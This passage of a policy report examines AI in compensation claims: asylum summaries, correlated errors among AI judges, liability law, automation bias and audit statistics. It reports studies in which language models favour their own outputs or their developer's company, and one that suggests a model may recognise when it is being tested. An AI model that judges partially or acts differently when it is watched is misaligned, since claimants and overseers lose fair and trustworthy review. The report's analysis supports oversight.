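The British Home Office piloted a similar tool, which summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot.

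In ordinary use, officials would have to find the faulty summaries themselves. Rereading the full transcript to do this would use up much of the time saved, but an official who does not reread it may refuse someone because the summary left out a threat or an arrest. The 9% figure combines these dangerous errors with missing references, which are mainly an inconvenience, so it does not measure how many applicants officials might wrongly refuse. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would have to repeat the test to know.

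The Home Office could measure the effect on applicants by giving the same interviews to two groups of officials, one with summaries and one without, and comparing their decisions. The AAA and the Australian department have not published such a comparison either. Britain's courts service (HMCTS), which also runs the tribunals that hear asylum appeals, is exploring AI case summaries too. Its paper *Why we're using AI* (2026) says that AI will not replace judicial decisions but gives no results.

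### Claims written with AI

Claimants use AI too, which can add to the work an operator hopes to save. In 2025 a worker asked Australia's Fair Work Commission, a workplace tribunal, to hear a complaint about a dismissal more than two years earlier, although the normal deadline is 21 days. The worker had used ChatGPT to prepare the application, and the tribunal refused to extend the deadline. Its president, Adam Hatcher, has named AI as a likely reason for a sharp rise in applications.

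That explanation is plausible, but a rise in claims alone is weak evidence for it. Applications to the National Redress Scheme grew from 262 a month in 2019–20 to 1,644 a month in 2024–25, but publicity, legal changes or commercial claims firms could explain much of that growth. A tribunal would need to know how many applicants used AI, and whether they would have applied without it.

More claims can be a good result. Many victims of mass harm never claim because the forms are too hard, and a chatbot that explains a 44-page form could help them. The same chatbot can also lead people with hopeless claims to apply, or turn a clear one-page complaint into 20 pages of legal argument. Staff have to read all of it, and it may cite court cases that don't exist.

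This can quickly cancel the benefit of AI on the other side of the desk. If a tool cuts the staff time per claim by a quarter, a one-third increase in claims uses up the entire saving:

0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1

An operator could ask on its form whether the applicant used AI, and promise that the answer will not affect the decision. It could then compare claims made with and without AI by how long they take and how often they succeed. If claims made with AI succeed about as often as the others, AI is probably bringing in people the scheme would otherwise have missed, and the operator should hire more staff before it tries to discourage such claims.

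## When the claim is about harm caused by AI

When a scheme compensates people for an AI system's mistakes, every valid claim is a case that the system got wrong. If a second AI system with similar weaknesses reviews these claims, it will do worse on them than it did in general testing.

Suppose a benefits agency's AI decides 100,000 cases and gets 10,000 of them wrong (all figures here are invented). A reviewing system that misses 10% of the errors leaves 1,000 wrong decisions uncorrected. One that tends to make the same mistakes as the first system, and so misses 60%, leaves 6,000. If this second reviewer also misjudged 4,000 of the other 90,000 cases, it would still be 90% accurate overall, so it could look good in a test.

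Mistakes that two decision-makers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. The correlation, r, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. If both are wrong at the same overall rate, p, the share of the first system's errors that the second repeats is:

share repeated = p + r(1 − p)

This follows from a standard formula for overlapping errors, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies to pairs of AI models. When p is 10%, a correlation of about 0.56 is enough to produce the 60% in the example.

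### Why adding AI judges helps so little

A scheme might hope to solve this by having several models vote. How much that helps depends on the average correlation between their errors. A panel of n judges is worth this many independent ones:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.5 count as 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8 votes. Adding more judges can never raise the total above 1 ÷ r, which is two votes here.

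*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

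Some of those errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes, while Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Those people came from a large pool of strangers, and caseworkers who share a manager and a rulebook may think more alike.

Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), a small model had to choose the better of two answers. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

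The study's other results are more convincing. On two sets of questions, forecasts that assumed independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points, while forecasts that allowed for correlation missed by less than one point. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. At 0.95, five answers from one model are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

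The same problem occurs with legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

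Multiple-choice tests may understate the danger that all the models get the same claim wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that they almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question. They sometimes did on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, and deciding what someone lost is usually an open-ended question. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of claims, no method of voting among them can get more than 95% right.

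A scheme could send claims to a person whenever a model seems unsure, but this would miss some errors that different models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small test of 46 science questions, that GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers and repeated them consistently when asked again.

### Whether models favour text like their own

If an AI system wrote the original refusal, a related model may judge it too favorably. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models, each from a single developer, judge each other's answers. To avoid mistaking better answers for favoritism, they compared how much support the same answers got from different judges. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others.

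Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Differences in skill could explain some of the rest. The Yi models wrote the weakest answers, which got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. A poor judge that often chose at random would produce much the same pattern.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar objection, that a model unable to solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer only because it cannot tell which answer is right. The study checked whether judges preferred their own wrong answers to equally wrong answers from other models. With this control, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. The bias is real in some models, but earlier studies exaggerated how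 common it is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

In a test with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

None of these experiments compared a claimant's own account with a refusal written by AI. A scheme could test this by having a person rewrite some refusals without changing the reasons, then checking whether the reviewing model decides differently. It could also avoid much of the problem by having the model decide from the original evidence before giving it the refusal.

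### How to lower the correlation, and how to test it

Supporters of AI review can reply that these correlations are not fixed. A scheme could use a different model from the one that made the decision, give it different data or ask it a different question.

Changing the model is the easiest of these and probably the least effective. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models, using two methods to read their judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared mistakes also depend on how accurate each model is, so replacing a good reviewer with a less accurate one for the sake of variety can do more harm than good.

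Products with different brand names may use the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. Newer models will therefore not necessarily be more independent, but they will make fewer mistakes in total, which may matter more.

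Different data is more promising. No model could have detected a false Robodebt from annual income alone, but even the same model might have detected it from the person's payslips. A new question can also help if it covers something the first system left out, such as whether the person worked all year. Rephrasing the same question does not help. Kohli tried new wording and a different order of answers, and the correlation barely changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

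A scheme can test directly whether the reviewing system tends to miss the first system's errors. Experts would check a random sample of the first system's decisions to find 100 errors, which would take about 1,000 decisions if 10% are wrong. The scheme would then give those cases to the reviewing system, along with 100 errors that human caseworkers had made. If the reviewing system misses 60% of the first system's errors but only 10% of the caseworkers', it probably has the same weaknesses as the first system. The first system's errors might also be harder to spot, so the scheme should give the same cases to a few caseworkers too.

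Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no experts. In a benefits case, it would ask each model two separate questions, whether a person was overpaid and whether the person was not overpaid. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. After adjusting for models' tendency to answer yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that pairs of models had both accepted. It cannot detect when two models consistently accept the same false debt, so passing it is only weak evidence that they share no errors.

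### Who holds the evidence

To prove that an AI system caused harm, a claimant needs to know what data it used, which version was running at the time and what staff did with the result. As with Horizon, the operator usually holds all of this information. If the operator has replaced the model without keeping a copy, nobody can rerun the decision.

Without those records, claimants may be unable to prove causation even when everyone accepts that the system was faulty. Suppose a lender's model rejects 20% of loan applicants, but a data error raises this to 26% in one district. Of 10,000 applicants there, it rejects 2,600, about 2,000 of whom it would have rejected without the error. Each rejected person has a 23% chance of being one of the 600 whom the error harmed. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the error more likely than not caused the rejection, so all 2,600 could lose.

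The lender could identify the 600 by correcting the data and running the applications again. If it has lost the records, a scheme could pay all 2,600 people 23% of a full award. But the people who were harmed would then get less than a quarter of their loss, and most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that computers work properly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. After Parliament repealed that section, courts returned to the presumption in older case law. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) confirms that this remained the rule.

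The Law Commission guidance that Tennison quotes compared computers with speedometers and traffic lights. But postmasters could not test Horizon the way a driver can test a speedometer on a measured road. If a defendant produced evidence of a fault, the prosecution had to prove that the system had worked. Few postmasters could produce that evidence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find the faults. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021.

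Section 69 might not have saved postmasters by itself, since a Fujitsu employee could have testified that Horizon was working properly. The postmasters also needed the records of known bugs, which the Post Office should have disclosed.

The presumption fits AI even less well than it fitted Horizon. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that the presumption is outdated for systems whose outputs are uncertain. A model that is wrong in one case out of ten may be working as its developer intended, so showing that it had not malfunctioned would be weak evidence that it was right about a particular person.

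A practical argument for the presumption is that it speeds up litigation and avoids technical disputes about reliability, as Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*. The ministry warned that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. Its January 2025 call for evidence therefore proposed to cover what software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device merely records (Mosby, *Call for evidence*). The distinction is sensible, because confirming that a phone stored a text message does not require an expert.

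Reform has been slow. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed amending the Victims and Courts Bill so that prosecutors would have to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. The legal charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), supported conditions of this kind, as did the Conservative front bench. When the House of Lords debated the bill on 10 March 2026, the presumption was still in force, and peers were discussing a narrower change to court procedure that would leave it in place. Lord Beamish thought the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

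Lord Beamish also said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, Horizon's predecessor. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband faced another fight. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system. Ending the presumption would not provide that access, and a change limited to criminal trials would not help people who claim compensation. A redress scheme can set its own rule that an operator who fails to produce the records of a decision loses the argument about what they would have shown.

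### What the EU's new product liability law offers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused their damage, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

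These rules would help with opaque learned models, but only if the claimant knows that AI was involved. The directive also excludes most of the direct losses from automated decisions:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Medically recognised psychological harm, and earnings lost because of it | Yes |
| Damage to private property, or loss of private data | Yes |
| A false debt, a refused loan or a wrongly stopped benefit | No |
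| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, without other damage | No |

Someone who developed depression after an AI system produced a false debt might be able to claim for the illness but not for the debt. The court would also have to accept that the software was defective, which under the directive means less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is unclear whether judges will apply that standard to a program that calculates benefits, or how far the directive covers software that a public body builds for its own use.

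Claimants will have to rely on other laws for financial losses and discrimination, and many of those laws do not make proof easier. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims that depend on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Software already on the market stays under the previous rules from 1985, so many people harmed by existing systems will not benefit from the new rules.

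### When the operator or its supplier provides the judge

The organisation whose AI caused the harm may also offer an AI system to decide the claims. The organisation knows the original software best and can start quickly, but it saves money on every valid claim the system refuses. The software's supplier has a further reason to avoid finding a general fault, because other customers might then claim too.

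A good accuracy score would not reveal this conflict. Suppose half of 10,000 claims are valid, and each successful claim costs the operator £5,000. One version of the system refuses 100 valid claims and pays 400 invalid ones, while another refuses 400 valid claims and pays 100 invalid ones. Both are 95% accurate, but the second makes 600 fewer payments and saves the operator £3 million. Whoever sets the threshold for approving a claim can choose between these versions without instructing the system to be unfair.

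The model itself may also favour its maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own company than on others, while Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's were not. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 the maximum, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. Each of these four companies' newest model was its least biased, though it may also have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

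Discussing the news is different from deciding a claim, but the identity a model is given can affect other judgments too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models that they were either themselves or a competitor, then asked them to rate job candidates, security technologies and medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to whatever matched the identity they had been given. Some differences were small. GPT-4o rated a candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. Its preference reversed when it was told that it was Gemini.

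Finke and Casper found no favouritism when models graded answers without being told which company's model had written them. Removing company names from claim files may therefore help, although the details of a claim will often reveal whose system it concerns. A scheme could test for favouritism by submitting the same claims with the company's name changed.

Independent administration, which the Horizon inquiry recommended, would not be enough if the administrator used a model from the company whose AI had caused the harm. The administrator would need to know which underlying model it was buying, since several suppliers can sell products built on the same one. A competitor's model would avoid some of the errors that a model from the same company would repeat, but the competitor might gain from making its rival look bad. The operator should still supply its records and rerun old decisions to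 find victims. Someone with no stake in the result should choose the model that decides the victims' claims, write its instructions and set its threshold.

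## Oversight that AI-assisted decisions on claims would need

An independent administrator with a well-chosen model still has to catch the model's mistakes. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each decision before it takes effect. But people often approve a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security, cites research that distinguishes following bad advice from missing problems the machine did not flag. A caseworker might approve a wrongful refusal because the software recommended it, or overlook the loss of a claimant's business because the software's summary left it out.

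### When reviewers notice a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

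A score can also do harm without being plainly wrong. Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

Some experiments probably exaggerate the problem, because the participants had little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers, who tend to rush, tasks they knew little about. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing their own kind of work. The radiologists were such experts, though no patient depended on their answers.

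A field study gives some support to human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate see a computer's risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them. But staff making real decisions with real consequences do not always catch errors, as the wrong fraud findings involving Michigan's staff show.

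### Time, authority and seeing the evidence first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A claims screen that takes one click to accept the AI's recommendation but a page of reasons to reject it would therefore encourage reviewers to accept. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the difference in effort.

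The evidence is mixed on whether giving reviewers more time helps. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. More time could help a caseworker who has to compare a 40-page file with the AI's summary, but it is unlikely to help one who has only the summary.

Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the AI. The Committee of Public Accounts wants future British schemes to have performance measures for timely processing. If managers count only finished claims, a caseworker who stops to investigate looks slow, so managers should also count the errors that caseworkers find.

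Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy who made their own identification first still switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Explanations are less reliable. They help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.

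If a caseworker takes six hours to decide a claim before looking at the AI's decision, the AI saves no time. It may still catch the caseworker's mistakes, but a scheme that adopted AI to clear a backlog can use this method only for some claims.

Reviewers can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI system decides 100,000 claims and gets 5,000 wrong (these figures are invented). If reviewers correct half of the errors but wrongly change 3% of the 95,000 correct decisions, they remove 2,500 errors and add 2,850, raising the total to 5,350. Managers could measure both effects by slipping claims with known answers into the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons on baggage scanners.

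Reviewing an AI's decisions on claims is hard because the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually correct, and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Refusing compensation probably does too. An organisation can make such a decision by software alone only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention,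 give their point of view and contest the decision.

The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data, which an automated decision can use only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Claims for depression or a lost career usually depend on medical records, and consent means little if claimants who refuse it must wait three years for a decision.

An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having a person sign off every decision. EU regulators' guidance requires meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An AI recommendation that caseworkers almost always approve might count for the same reason. In 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied.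 If they claim a trade secret, they must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to explain.

Enforcement can be severe, but it is slow. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026 that the Dutch privacy regulator had fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed, and even if the fine stands, it does not repay the drivers' lost income.

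Article 22 may still change. The Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law, but the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the change in an early draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they will now negotiate with the European Parliament.

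Britain loosened its restrictions on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Its law now allows significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health data. A British redress scheme can therefore automate decisions about false debts more easily than decisions about the illnesses that followed.

### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act regulates certain AI systems even when a person makes the final decision. It classes a system as high-risk if it helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. This also applies to systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. *Recital 61*, an explanatory passage in the Act, cites the risks of bias, error and opacity.

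Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* show where the boundary lies:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting decisions in small claims | Transcribing hearings |
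| Suggesting outcomes for repetitive cases | Sorting claims by type |
| Choosing precedents that fit the facts | Building a timeline of events from the evidence |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Answering the public's questions about procedure |

The Commission does not class transcription as high-risk, though it accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect people's fundamental rights. A careful scheme would still test its transcription for accuracy.

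Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time per decision. The organisation must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

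These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Rule | Current date |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for new systems in courts and dispute resolution | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |
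| The same duties for public authorities' existing systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public scheme that launches a new high-risk system in 2028 would probably have to comply at once. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general, but that date comes from the article on systems already in use.

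Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it and of the decision's main elements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the 2026 amendment did not change the dates of duties it did not mention, so this right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may not help many claimants yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems seems to cover this right as well. Until then, the GDPR's right to an explanation is more useful, although it covers only automated decisions.

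### What private claims facilities escape

A company that compensates its own customers is a party to the dispute. The draft guidelines put AI that parties use outside the high-risk category for justice, so a company could probably use AI to value claims against itself without meeting the duties for high-risk systems. An arbitrator using the same software to decide the same claims would have to meet those duties, even though the company has a stronger reason to refuse the claims.

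A facility could argue that its offers have no legal effect until accepted, but that argument is weak when the claimant needs the money and signs away the right to sue, as many did with BP's quick payments. Private facilities cannot avoid the GDPR in the same way, but Article 22 stops applying once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The AI Act separately covers AI that decides who gets essential public benefits, but public compensation schemes may also fall outside the Act, because it is unclear whether compensation for a past wrong is such a benefit.

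### Automatic approval with human decisions on refusals

Software could approve claims and leave the rest for people to decide, which would make better use of staff time. Carney lists human oversight of adverse decisions among the reforms that scholars proposed after Robodebt. The UN Compensation Commission took a similar approach to its departure claims, without AI.

Suppose the system recommends approving 70,000 of the 100,000 claims, and a full human assessment takes six hours and costs £50 an hour. Approving the 70,000 automatically saves £21 million in assessment costs. If each claim is worth £2,000, automatic approval is cheaper than checking every claim as long as fewer than 15% of the approvals are invalid. At £20,000 each, the limit falls to 1.5%. Automatic approval is therefore best for small, similar losses. Claimants may also learn what the software accepts, so staff should check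 some approvals at random.

An approved claim can still be partly refused. Someone who claims £20,000 and automatically receives £2,000 has lost most of the claim, so a person should decide any award below the amount requested. Automatic payment can also count as an automated decision under Article 22, so the scheme still needs a law that authorises it or the claimant's consent.

If staff see only the claims that the software recommends refusing, they will expect to refuse most of them. The scheme could hide the recommendation and mix in some claims that the software recommends approving. Staff would then have to read the evidence to tell the two kinds apart.

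### Hearings, appeals and reasons

A right to a human hearing protects people whose cases are hard to put on a form. In the experiments on robot judges, hearings made AI decisions seem fairer, but the experiments did not test whether hearings made them more accurate. A hearing is worth holding only if the person who conducts it can change the result. Few victims of Robodebt reached a tribunal, so schemes should offer hearings automatically for the most serious losses instead of waiting for people to ask.

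The same model should not decide an appeal, and neither should a similar model that tends to make the same errors. The safest approach is for a person who has not seen the refusal to decide the appeal from the original evidence. After deciding, that person can read the AI's reasons to check for anything they missed.

People can use these rights only if they know that AI was involved. A decision letter should state what the AI did, which records it used, which facts decided the claim and how to correct any errors in them. Once designed, such a letter costs little to send. However, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that affected the decision. Testers can check by changing a fact that the letter relies on and running the claim again. If the letter gives a missing payslip as the reason for refusal, but adding the payslip does not change the decision, the explanation is probably false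 or incomplete.

### What a clean audit proves

A scheme also needs to know how often its decisions are wrong, including those that nobody appeals. Auditors can pick decisions at random and have people decide the claims again without seeing the original result. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1%, 300 checks would all come back clean about 4.9% of the time. A clean result would therefore be surprising if the true rate were 1% or more. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule for 95% confidence:

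highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 clean checks support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. The limit rises if auditors find errors:

| Errors in 300 checks | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Checking 300 decisions is about as informative for a scheme that makes a million decisions as for one that makes 10,000. Very large schemes can therefore be audited with relatively few checks, but a low error rate can still mean many victims. If 300 checks on a scheme with 500,000 decisions find no errors, there could still be almost 5,000. An audit also covers only the version of the system it tested, so checks have to continue after each update.

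Doing 300 blind checks at six hours each would take 1,800 hours. Briefly reviewing all 100,000 decisions, at 15 minutes each, would take 25,000 hours, enough for more than 4,000 blind checks. The brief reviews might correct more individual mistakes, but the blind checks would give a much better idea of whether the system works. Blind checks do not directly help a wrongly refused claimant outside the sample, so they cannot replace a human decision on that refusal.

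### Small groups and reviewers who make mistakes

Small groups need samples of their own. If 2% of claimants wrote in a minority language, a sample of 300 would include about six of them. Even if all six decisions were right, the error rate for the group could plausibly be as high as 39%. To show that the rate is below 1%, auditors need to check about 300 decisions from that group alone. Ten such groups would need 3,000 checks, or 18,000 hours of work. If a group has only 200 members, auditors should check every decision.

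Refusals need a separate sample for the same reason. In the invented scheme, a random sample of 300 decisions would include about 90 refusals. If reviewers found no errors in those 90, they could conclude only that the error rate among refusals was below about 3.3%.

Publishing error rates by group would show outsiders whose claims are most often decided wrongly, but the operator first has to know who belongs to each group. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets more organisations process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Publishing figures for very small groups could identify people, so an independent auditor might have to see those figures in private.

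The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 300 decisions supports an error rate below about 1.7%, not 1%, and they would need to check 500 to support 1%. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they misjudge 5% of claims, they will disagree with a perfect system about 15 times in 300. Another expert should settle these disagreements without knowing which decision came from the AI.

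The scheme also has to define an error before the audit starts. Two careful people can value the same lost business at £40,000 and £45,000. The auditors might count as errors only wrong eligibility decisions and awards that differ from their own valuation by more than 20%. If managers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make almost any system look accurate.

### Tests before launch and the power to stop

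The AI can be tested fairly cheaply on past claims before any claimant depends on it. But past decisions may be wrong, and a model that agreed perfectly with Michigan's old fraud findings would have been terrible. So two experts should decide the old claims afresh for the test. A new scheme has no past claims, so people could decide the first 400 while the AI also works on them, but its decisions wouldn't affect the outcomes.

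After launch, someone needs the power to stop the system. A stopping rule set in advance is harder to dispute than an official's concern. For example, the scheme might stop automatic decisions if auditors find five or more errors in 300 checks. If the true error rate is an acceptable 0.5%, this rule would wrongly stop the system only about 2% of the time. If the rate is 3%, it would stop the system about 95% of the time. A stricter limit of two or more errors would catch more faults, but it would also stop a system with the acceptable 0.5% error rate in about 44% of audits.

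Stopping a faulty system protects only future claimants. The scheme also has to find earlier decisions with the same fault and reopen them without waiting for appeals, so it must keep the evidence, the instructions and the version of the model behind each decision. The AI Act's oversight article requires that a person can stop a system, but not that anyone reopens its past decisions. An operator under pressure to clear its queue has a reason to avoid both stopping the system and reopening decisions, so it would be better for an independent regulator or a standing redress body to have the power to order them.

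### The cost in time

Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from other settings. In this table, a caseworker-year is 1,500 hours, and the costs are for the invented scheme with 100,000 claims:

| Safeguard | Caseworker-years | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute approval of every decision | 17 | Experiments and field studies, with mixed results |
| Full human decision on 30,000 refusals | 120 | The UN Commission used a similar division without AI |
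| Hearings for 3,000 people, four hours each | 8 | Experiments on perceived fairness |
| Fresh human appeal for 6,000 people | 24 | Indirect, from tests of errors that models share |
| Disclosure of AI use, with reasons | Few | Partly required by law; experiments on explanations are mixed |
| Test on 400 claims, two experts each | 3 | Small pilots, such as the Home Office's asylum summaries |
| 300 blind checks for each of ten groups | 12 | Sound statistics, but a proposal for AI redress |
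| Published error rates by group | Few, once the checks exist | A proposal |
| Stopping the system and reopening 5,000 cases | 20 | A proposal as a routine power; governments have reopened cases under legal pressure |

Heavy oversight would bring back some of the delay that AI was meant to remove. A team of 100 caseworkers could glance at every decision in two months. Deciding the refusals properly, with the hearings, appeals, tests and checks in the table, would take them about 20 months, or longer if they had to reopen cases. Assessing every claim themselves would take four years. The 70,000 people with automatic approvals would not have to wait for any of this oversight. The delay would fall on people whom the system would have refused, and those refused wrongly would otherwise get nothing.

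Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the claims are worth. Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 refusals are wrong. If quick approval catches half of them and a full human decision catches 90%, the full decisions correct another 1,200 refusals, at about £7,200 each. That is a good use of money if a typical claim is worth £50,000, but not if it is worth £2,000. For small claims, it would be more sensible to relax the rules on proof so that the software refuses fewer people, and keep full human decisions for those who object.
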